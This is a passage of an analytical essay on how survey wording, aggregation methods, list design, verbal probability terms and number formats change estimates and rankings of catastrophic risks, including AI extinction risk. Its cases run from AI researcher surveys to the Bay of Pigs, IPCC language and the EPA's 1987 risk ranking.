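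*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues are more cautious because the questions also differed in other ways. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates.

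The gap between the two forecasts matters for any estimate of risk up to 2100. The machines that worry people most will probably exist for half the century under the first forecast, but probably won't exist until after 2100 under the second.

The team also varied how people expressed their uncertainty. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for a probability for each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from the 2022 survey, which had combined both formats, so the researchers had come to expect faster progress whichever way the team asked. A change between two surveys with the same wording can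 be informative even when neither survey's estimate is reliable, which supports Karger's plan to track estimates of existential risk over time.

### How wording moved estimates of extinction

The wording of the extinction questions made much less difference. The table shows the results for three versions, all of them in percentages.

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
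|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, but its median estimate was twice as high. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few more people choosing 10% instead of 5% can move the median from one to the other. The share of people giving at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, which is not quite statistically significant for samples of this size.

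The mean answer to the third question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first. The third should have produced the highest answers, because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and outcomes other than extinction could count as extremely bad. Its mean was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to the other outcomes. If so, asking about one disaster on its own tends to produce a higher figure than asking about it alongside the alternatives.

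Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the more basic objection that questions framed around extinction promote the idea of an AI apocalypse. Comparing these versions can't answer that objection, because they all mentioned extinction.

Comparisons between surveys are even less reliable, because several things differ at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first question in the table. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. But the Harvard survey also offered ranges instead of a blank box, added a phrase to the question and took place more than two years later.

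A question can also produce a percentage that is not a probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say that each of several scenarios for AI progress best matched the world in 2030. The institute first reported the average for the "rapid" scenario as a probability. *Introducing LEAP* describes how, after critics objected, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario. The two statements differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

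### How combining the estimates changes the result

The analyst then has to combine the answers, and the choice of method can matter more than the wording did in the surveys of AI researchers. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 1.4%.

The table shows what happens when one expert takes a more extreme view.

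| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 1.7% |

When three people's estimates are combined, a sceptic who answers "one in a million" instead of "one in a thousand" can cut the geometric mean to a tenth while hardly changing the arithmetic mean.

Each method suits a different purpose. If an official thinks that one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, the chance of a catastrophe is the mean, 8.7%. The mean is also the right figure for calculating expected loss. The median describes a typical expert. The geometric mean makes sense if each expert is estimating the same number and tends to be wrong by some factor, too high as often as too low. titotal gives a reason to expect errors of this kind. The chance that an asteroid ends humanity is the chance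 that it is on course to hit the Earth, times the chance that nobody deflects it, times the chance that nobody survives. Errors in these factors multiply too, so the final estimates can spread over many orders of magnitude.

Some analysts apply the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 25% becomes 1 to 3. For the three experts, this gives 1.5%, almost the same as before. The two versions differ more when some estimates are close to 100%.

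If one expert says 0%, both versions of the geometric mean become zero, however worried the others are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which applies all four methods to the XPT forecasts, leaves out the zeros, but this removes the most sceptical forecasters and so raises the result. Asking for estimates in the 1-in-X format would have prevented zeros, because no value of X gives exactly zero.

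The method of combining estimates can also decide which threat ranks first. Suppose the same three experts put a second threat at 2%, 3% and 4%. Its mean and median are both 3%, and its geometric mean is 2.9%. The first threat ranks higher by the mean, at 8.7%, but lower by the median or the geometric mean.

The XPT forecasts contain a similar reversal. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was five times as high for AI as for nuclear war. But *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that at the fifth percentile of the XPT forecasts, excluding zeros, the estimate was over seven times as high for nuclear war as for AI. The forecasters disagreed more about AI, so its rank depends on whether the analyst reports a typical view or an optimistic one.

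### How picking and rating produce different lists

Compilers of ranked lists avoid asking for small probabilities, but their choices also affect the answer. They decide whether respondents pick threats or rate them, what counts as a single threat, what to call it and how far ahead to look.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields, and each then picked the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Attacks with weapons or on computer systems and the centralisation of power were near the top on both measures. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th among the picks but 20th by severity. This may be because experts picked vivid risks from outside their own fields, or because they cared about something that the severity scale did not measure.

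The two lists agree most where the gaps in support between risks were largest. The leading risk, chosen by 26.8% of experts, was more than three percentage points ahead of the second. The third was half a point ahead of the next two, a difference of one or two people, so the order of these three could change if the researchers ran the same survey again.

### How splitting and merging items moves ranks

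The World Economic Forum's survey shows how much the answers depend on the list of risks. Six of its 33 risks are environmental, but a single item covers all biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards. The Forum includes both accidents at chemical plants and the deliberate use of nuclear weapons in that item.

| Environmental risk | Share of votes for 2026 | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
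| Extreme weather events | 8% | 1st |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 1% | 2nd |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 3rd |
| Natural resource shortages | 2% | 6th |
| Pollution | 1% | 10th |
| Earthquakes, volcanoes and other non-weather disasters | 1% | Below 10th |

The effect of splitting a threat depends on the counting method. For the 2026 list, each respondent had one vote, so splitting a threat divides its votes. Geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18% and armed conflict second with 14%. The six environmental risks together received about 15%, so a single environmental item would have been roughly level with armed conflict. If the Forum had split geoeconomic confrontation into sanctions, tariffs and investment controls, and its votes had divided equally, each would have had 6%. Without any respondent changing their mind, armed conflict would then have come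 first and the three new items fifth to seventh.

Respondents rated every item on the ten-year list separately, so splitting a threat does not reduce its score, but the parts can fill several places and push other threats down. Five of the top ten risks are environmental. If the Forum merged those five into one item that still ranked first, AI would rise from 5th to 3rd, and weapons of mass destruction would rise from 20th to 16th or higher.

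Merging related risks into one entry is not necessarily more accurate. Droughts, the collapse of ice sheets and the loss of species may need different policies, so there are good reasons to list them separately. But there are equally good reasons to separate nuclear war from a leak at a chemical plant. The number of environmental risks in the top ten therefore depends partly on how the compilers divided the risks before anyone answered the survey.

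Some threats also fall under more than one item. The Forum's definition of infectious diseases includes releases of man-made pathogens, so an engineered pandemic could count there, under biological weapons, or under the harms of frontier technologies, which include biotechnology. In the 2026 vote, three respondents who feared an engineered pandemic could each have chosen a different item. The Forum suspects a similar problem with AI. Climate change is not on the list of risks. The Forum classes it as a "structural force" that influences them, and mentions it in the definitions of extreme weather, infectious diseases and several others.

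The Forum's global survey has one item for cyber threats, "cyber insecurity". Its separate survey of over 11,000 business leaders, who pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years, lists "cyber insecurity" and "cyber warfare" separately. In Georgia, the first came top and the second came fifth, so cyber threats took two of the top five places, when they could have taken only one in the global survey.

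### How names and time horizons move ranks

The Forum also renamed the cyber item in the latest edition of its global survey, from "cyber espionage and warfare" to "cyber insecurity", to update and clarify the risk. The Forum says the basic concept of each risk has stayed broadly consistent, but the current definition includes ransomware, data theft and online fraud, which most people would not call espionage or warfare. The item ranks 6th over two years. If its rank differs from the previous year's, nobody can tell how much of the change came from events and how much from the name. The Forum could find out with AI Impacts' method, by showing half its respondents the old name and half the new one.

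Changing the time horizon moves ranks further than any of these choices seems to. Critical change to Earth systems ranks 24th over two years and 3rd over ten. Most of this movement is probably real, because respondents expect environmental damage to build up slowly. A new horizon changes the question rather than biasing the answers, and it changes probability estimates too.

Probabilities for different time horizons constrain one another, so a reader who has the two-year and ten-year figures can make a reasonable guess about the years between. Ranks don't constrain one another in this way, so an official planning for the next five years who sees geoeconomic confrontation ranked 1st over two years and 19th over ten can't work out its five-year rank.

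## How audiences read ranks, words and numbers

People who publish a risk estimate know what they meant by it, but readers see only a word, a number or a rank. One such misunderstanding came before the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

### The "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs

The CIA planned to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess the plan. On 3 February 1961 they wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

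*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people understood this phrase. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote it, meant it as a warning, much as a C grade means "fair" work. He said 15 years later that the Joint Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also took it to mean that the plan would probably fail, though he thought it was the best opportunity to remove Castro. The head of the Marine Corps, David Shoup, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings, and Kennedy believed the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the plan. When the invasion failed that April, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

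More recently, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what probability "a fair chance" suggested. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice Gray's figure.

If Gray had written "30%", Kennedy could hardly have taken it as an endorsement, but the number alone would have left out what success depended on. Gray's phrase is in the last of 17 conclusions in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. In an earlier one, the Joint Chiefs were fairly optimistic about the landing itself but wrote that ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The estimate would also have been out of date by April, because the plan had changed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the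 Joint Chiefs were judging a landing near the port of Trinidad, but the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs.

### Sherman Kent's scale

In 1951, Sherman Kent and his colleagues at the CIA wrote in an intelligence estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he meant a probability of about 65%, which shocked the chairman of the State Department's planning staff, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

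The phrase had therefore misled its authors as well as its readers, because the board had agreed on the wording but not on how likely an attack was. Vague language suits a public statement like the Center for AI Safety's, but the State Department needed an estimate of that likelihood.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first tried to assign odds to 11 phrases, but decided that these distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades.

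| Phrase | Probability | Margin | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points | 2–12% |

The scale suited questions such as whether a country would attack its neighbour, but it has no grade between 2% and impossibility. The superforecasters' median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100 is below 2%, as are most of Ord's estimates.

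Kent also wanted to reserve the word "possible", without a modifier, for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he hoped readers would make contingency plans for them. This word choice expresses Lohn's distinction between a low probability and ignorance, and it might suit a threat such as an unknown disease better than a guess of 5%.

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scale. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that writers on such speculative subjects can convey only a general impression, and that fixed definitions give language a false precision. Kent conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up trying to get the scale printed in every estimate. The CIA's *Review War and Chance* describes how such scales spread through US intelligence after 2007, and printing one is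 now routine.

### Whether readers follow a printed scale

Psychologists have tested the poets' prediction on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also publishes a table defining its likelihood terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences, most of them verbatim from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

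Some volunteers had no guidance, some could open the IPCC's table at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below compares the median answers of people who saw ranges in the text with those of people who did not.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Without ranges in the text | With ranges in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
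| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no ranges, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" could mean less than 70%.

The separate table helped only a little. Averaged over the four terms, 13.5% of the people who could open it gave lowest and highest values that both fell within the IPCC's range, compared with 6.1% of those who had no guidance. Putting the ranges in the text helped more, reducing the share of best guesses outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

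The results for the low-probability terms may exaggerate the problem. Budescu and colleagues changed four sentences so that each term would appear equally often, which made some of them hard to read. In one, heat waves and heavy rain were "very unlikely" to "not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives could have given a high number by mistake.

Many readers also gave answers that put at least some terms in the wrong order, including 64% of those who saw no ranges in the text and 50% of those who did. A compiler who labels one threat "unlikely" and another "very unlikely" therefore can't rely on readers to see which is less probable. A numbered list would at least show the order.

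Later studies found much the same pattern. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a survey with 25 samples in 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people understood the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that overall, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning with words alone, and 40% with numbers added.

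Another remedy is to define probability words by what people say they mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the official scales of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence. In one test, the researchers set the boundaries from American answers. About 40% of Australian and British readings matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

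Basing a verbal probability scale on everyday use would make it less useful for comparing catastrophes. Ordinary readers think "very unlikely" covers a wider range than the IPCC's 0 to 10%, so the scale would have to define the term more broadly. All eleven threats in Ord's table would then be "very unlikely", including AI at 1 in 10.

The severity of an event can also affect how people interpret a word describing its probability, according to earlier work that Budescu and colleagues cite. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a different probability in an entry about extinction than in one about floods, even if the compilers used one scale throughout.

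Budescu advises printing the words and a range together, and narrowing the range wherever the evidence allows. In the experiment, readers' own ranges for "very likely" were typically 23 percentage points wide when the text gave the full IPCC range, and 11 points wide when it gave a five-point range. Following this advice, a compiler could write "very unlikely (1–5%)" for one threat and "very unlikely (0.01–0.1%)" for another. The experiment doesn't show whether readers would notice the difference, because its narrowest range was five percentage points wide.

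### Whether numbers make officials overconfident

Many intelligence officials worry that a number looks more scientific than the judgement behind it. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. If the worry is justified, leaders who receive numbers will probably be more willing to take risks based on them.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether people respond differently to likelihoods given in words and in percentages. The participants were 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at around the rank of colonel, and people recruited online. They read about proposed operations, such as a special forces attempt to rescue three American hostages from a compound in Syria. Half saw the likelihoods in words, such as "likely",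 and half saw percentages, such as 65%. All rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when likelihoods were percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | Hostage rescue, drone strike, military aid | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
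| 1,458 people online | Hostage rescue, drone strike, military aid | −0.45 |

Numbers did not increase support for acting in any of the three groups. Among the Air University officials, average support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But numbers made little difference overall among the War College officials, so the experiment is better evidence that numbers don't encourage gambling than that they make officials cautious.

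Friedman and colleagues leave open why support fell. Participants may have considered the risks more carefully, or they may have distrusted decisions based on numbers. The hostage scenario suggests one explanation. Analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" that a raid would then save them, which sounds encouraging. The percentages were 65% and 80%, and multiplying them gives only a 52% chance of success. Readers can't make that calculation from the words alone. Ord's estimate for AI is also a product of two probabilities.

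The result doesn't apply straightforwardly to catastrophes. In these scenarios, acting was the gamble, so less support for acting meant more caution. Ignoring a pandemic threat is also a gamble, so an official who becomes less keen on a new safety programme after seeing a probability is being less cautious about the disease.

Numbers can also confuse people when they conflict. In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman reports answers of 95% from the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit, 60% from the agency's deputy director and 30% or 40% from teams assigned to argue the sceptical side. Others were around 70% or 80%. Obama said that the discussion had provided "not more certainty but more confusion". But the advisers did disagree, and words such as "probably" would only have hidden it. They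 lacked a way to combine the answers, as does an official who hears 6% from one group and 1% from another.

Officials can be less accurate when they have to produce numbers themselves. In a second experiment, the War College officials and another online group estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages, mainly because they gave too many answers near 0% and 100%. Scoring the verbal answers by what the words usually mean, instead of by official definitions, reduced the difference to 6%. Among the better-performing half of the participants, there was no significant difference.

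This fits the earlier evidence that rounding did little harm to most forecasters but much more to superforecasters. Percentages help people who can use them, and some of that skill may be easy to teach. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved probability judgements in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

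### How people read small probabilities

Ord writes risks as "1 in 30" and "1 in 1,000", a format that makes them feel larger. A risk of 1 in 12, for example, feels larger than the equal risk of 3 in 36. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) tested this in *"1-in-X" bias* with 975 people, who imagined learning the risk of catching a disease on a trip abroad. For malaria in Kenya, some read "1 in 13" and others read the equivalent "7 in 91".

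The 1-in-X format raised ratings by an average of 0.27 standard deviations across five experiments. The effect was 0.63 when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high" and 0.19 when they answered in numbers. The format also made people slightly more likely to say they would cancel the trip, by 0.17 standard deviations. People with more numerical skill gave more accurate answers, but the format affected them just as much.

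People overestimated the risk in both formats. The four diseases had an average probability of about 14%. People who answered in numbers overestimated by an average of 6 percentage points after reading 1-in-X figures and 3.5 points after reading the other format, so the 1-in-X format accounted for less than half of the 6-point error.

Earlier experiments that Sirota and colleagues cite found that 1-in-X figures also seem larger than equivalent percentages. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics may therefore worry readers slightly more than 3.3% would. But in all these experiments, people judged one risk at a time. When people compare two ratios side by side, they tend to neglect the second number in each, so 10 in 130 can seem larger than 1 in 13. Readers of a table of eleven threats are likely to make such comparisons, so the effect found for single risks may not apply there.

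This effect is also far smaller than the fall in the public's estimates of extinction risk when the XPT's organisers asked for answers in the 1-in-X format. The two results are compatible because reading a probability is a different task from estimating one.

The lowest probability Sirota and colleagues used was 1 in 83, and many estimates of extinction are far lower. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found that people have great difficulty telling very small probabilities apart unless they also get fairly detailed comparisons with other risks. The superforecasters' medians for extinction, for example, were 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.0018% for natural pathogens. A reader who takes both to mean "almost no chance" will miss that the first is about 40 times the second, whereas a ranked list alone would at least show which is larger.

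Comparisons can make small probabilities easier to understand, but they can also affect how serious a threat seems. "Less likely than dying from lightning" makes a threat sound negligible, and "as likely as a house fire" makes it sound like something to insure against. A compiler who wants only to show relative size can say that nuclear war is about 40 times as likely as natural pathogens to cause extinction, which readers can understand without a sense of how small 0.0018% is.

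Analysts may also hesitate to publish a range for fear of losing readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found only a small loss of trust, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. They used facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with fairly narrow ranges. Readers could react quite differently to a range as wide as Lohn's 0.1% to 99.7%, which looks like an admission that the expert knows almost nothing.

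### How people read places on a list

A ranked list avoids small probabilities, but readers can still misjudge the differences between its items. Isaac and Schindler (2014) found in *The Top-Ten Effect* that consumers mentally divide ranked lists into groups that end at round numbers, such as the top 10 or top 25, and exaggerate the difference between neighbouring items on either side of a boundary, such as the 10th and 11th.

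Readers probably see larger gaps between ranks just after round numbers, rather than mistakenly treating ranks as evenly spaced. In Ord's table, nuclear war is fifth and climate change sixth, and Ord gives both a probability of 1 in 1,000. A reader who thinks in terms of a "top five" will still see a difference between them, and will group nuclear war with the fourth item, which Ord considers 20 times as likely.

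Experts use such boundaries too. Talbot's "top ten" argument for risk matrices implies that the tenth risk clearly belongs in the group but the eleventh may not. Readers who looked only at the World Economic Forum's top ten risks by likelihood for 2020 would not have seen infectious diseases.

Isaac and Schindler studied consumers, and a minister comparing disasters has more reason than a shopper to ignore round-number cutoffs. Compilers could easily reduce the problem by showing where the large gaps between risks are, as the bands in a risk register do, so that readers don't have to invent their own groupings.

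### Which extinction threats come to mind

Readers also come to any list with their own ideas about which threats matter. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. The researchers compared the answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people picked up to three causes from a list.

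| Cause of extinction | Named without prompting, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI and nuclear war were the only threats that more people chose when they saw them on a list. The increase for AI is more striking because YouGov respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while most of the others named three. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

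The order of the top threats depends on how answers are grouped. Climate change was the most common single answer, but 75% of people named some form of war or weapons of mass destruction, compared with 65% who named climate change or another environmental problem.

The public's order is very different from the experts'. Almost three times as many people named cosmic events as named AI. In the XPT, AI experts thought AI was about 750 times as likely as non-human causes to end humanity, and even the superforecasters thought it nearly 90 times as likely. Most British readers would learn from a ranked list with AI at the top that they have the order wrong, but not how large the difference in probability is.

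How often people name a threat does not show how probable they think it is. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The respondents were in another country, and such answers depend heavily on the format of the question. Still, someone could well leave AI off a list of three threats and then, when asked, give it a probability that most experts would consider high.

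### Telling the public about AI risk

Ranks and probabilities could therefore push the same readers in opposite directions. Someone who had never thought of AI as an extinction threat may worry more on seeing it ranked first, while someone who would have guessed 15% may worry less on learning that the median AI expert in the XPT estimated 3%. This is a prediction from the surveys that no experiment described here has tested.

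The closest evidence is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which describes a Harvard event where the audience answered the same questions before and after hearing about AI risk. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Harvard physicist then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

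Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. This overstates the change, since the answers came in wide bands, 61% of people did not change theirs, and the mean rose by only about 6 percentage points. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

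Soares was also a co-author of the survey, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. People who have just listened to an author argue that AI could kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The event shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' numbers in the short term, but the effect of a stated probability on its own remains unknown because the researchers tested the event as a whole.

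The survey also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed and 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% must have done both. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement with the statement is therefore a poor guide to how large people think the risk is.

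None of these experiments compares a ranked list with probabilities for the same threats. In a simple, direct test, researchers could show randomly chosen groups Ord's eleven threats as a bare ranking, as percentages, as 1-in-X figures or as bands with both words and numbers, then ask everyone how many times as likely one threat is as another and how certain the compiler seemed to be. Readers of the ranking would have to guess the ratios, and readers of the probabilities might ignore the smallest figures, so it is not obvious which group would come closer to what Ord meant.

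## Whether lists or numbers change attention and spending

Experiments on readers show how people interpret a rank or a percentage, but not whether anyone then spends money differently. Publishing a list or an estimate could lead officials and journalists to discuss a threat, change the threat's share of funding, or help the same budget prevent more harm. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others, because a government might hold hearings about engineered pandemics without funding anything, or double the budget and waste it.

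### How the EPA ranked its problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to guide its priorities by ranking risks. For the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), a group of officials spent a year comparing the environmental problems that the agency might tackle. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, explains why they thought this was necessary in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. In theory, the EPA would fund possible projects in order of benefit until the money ran out, but in practice managers argued over small increases or cuts to existing programmes, and hardly anybody asked whether one programme did more good than another.

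The officials divided the agency's possible work into 31 problem areas, such as hazardous air pollutants, pesticide residues on food and abandoned waste sites. They chose these areas, rather than dividing the work by pollutant, to match the decisions managers made. They ranked the areas separately for cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems and "welfare effects" such as poor visibility. They did not combine the four rankings or decide which kind of risk mattered most, so no problem ranked first overall.

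They also left out how hard and costly each risk would be to control, and whether the EPA had any legal power over it. According to Morgenstern, ignoring controllability made the project less threatening to participants because the results did not translate directly into priorities. That probably made it easier to agree on a ranking, but it also meant that nobody could divide a budget using the ranking alone.

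### How the ranking compared with budgets and opinion polls

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarised the mismatch between the officials' ranking and the EPA's work. The table adds the level of public concern that the EPA found in opinion polls.

| Problem | Risk, according to the officials | Public concern | Federal attention and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Relatively low | High | Extensive |
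| Pesticides | Higher | Medium | Far less |
| Indoor air pollution | Higher | Low | Far less |

The EPA's programmes followed public opinion more closely than its own officials' judgement of risk. In an interview for EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), the agency's head, Lee Thomas, said it needed to explain risks better. But he added that the public cares whether a risk is voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, factors the officials had deliberately ignored. Better information would not have removed the part of the disagreement that was about values.

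The mismatch doesn't prove the EPA was wasting money on waste sites, either. The officials ranked the risks that remained after existing controls, and acknowledged that some might be low because the agency was working on them. Suppose a hypothetical clean-up programme holds deaths from waste sites at 10 a year, and 500 people a year would die without it. A ranking of remaining risk counts only the 10. An official who moved the money to a problem that kills 100 people a year could prevent at most 100 deaths and would allow another 490. Estimates of catastrophic risk can mislead in the same way, because they usually assume present efforts will continue.

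### What followed from the ranking

Thomas expected comparative risk to play a growing part in budgets, but said the EPA also had to meet its legal obligations. Those obligations left little room for setting budgets by risk. By Morgenstern's count, Congress had given the agency nine major statutes, many with specific goals and deadlines. The agency did not have enough money to meet them all, and Congress did not accept "we were working on something more important" as an excuse. GAO also blamed the statutes for the gap between risk and priorities.

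William Reilly, who led the agency after Thomas, had outside scientists check the ranking and asked senior managers which actions would have the biggest payoff in reducing the most serious problems (Illinois Municipal Review, 1990). The ranking lacked that information. A manager could learn from it that indoor air pollution was a large risk, but not whether anyone could reduce it cheaply.

EPA's Science Advisory Board set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts to review the ranking and compare the risks again using newer data. Reilly presented the result, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), in a speech at the National Press Club, which he used to start a national debate. Americans were then spending about $100 billion a year, public and private, on protecting the environment. *EPA Journal* (1991) continued the debate, covering the questions of whether Congress and the EPA should use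 comparative risk to set priorities and whether the science was good enough. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (June 1991) examined ways to make environmental programmes more cost-effective, when spending on pollution control was on course to reach $160 billion a year by 2000.

LSU Law describes the ranking as a "cudgel" in the later fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections, a use its compilers may not have intended.

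This is good evidence that a ranking can put a question on the agenda and keep it there for years. The evidence that rankings changed spending is much weaker, plausibly because an agency can do little with a better list of its duties when statutes don't let it choose between them.

The EPA had more success with numbers when it was choosing between individual rules. Morgenstern says it typically calculated the cost per cancer case avoided for each proposed regulation and applied a similar cut-off to all of them. This made decisions about new rules more consistent, though Morgenstern does not report how many cases the practice prevented. Some observers thought it led the agency to pay less attention to things it could not quantify, such as ecological damage. An agency that compared catastrophes only by probability might similarly neglect the threats hardest to estimate.

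### National risk registers

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether a national risk register changes government spending. The UK's register would be a good subject for one because its scores change between editions. The government raised its score for water infrastructure failure, for example, so an evaluator could compare the subsequent change in spending on water resilience with the change for risks whose scores stayed the same.

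Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the findings that led officials to raise the score could also have led them to spend more on water without any register. The evaluator would have to find out whether spending rose when officials learned of the findings or only after they published the new score.

### The 2026 dispute over forecasting grants

Philanthropic donors have spent a good deal on probability estimates, and in 2026 a dispute began over whether this had benefited anyone. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a former number one forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argues that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting.

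The author compares forecasting with blockchain, arguing that enthusiasts of both look for problems to use their tool on, when they should start with a problem and ask which tool would solve it. The author also thinks that donors have spent enough on forecasting to expect results by now. Supporters of other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, but the author knows of hardly any case where a forecast demonstrably improved an important decision.

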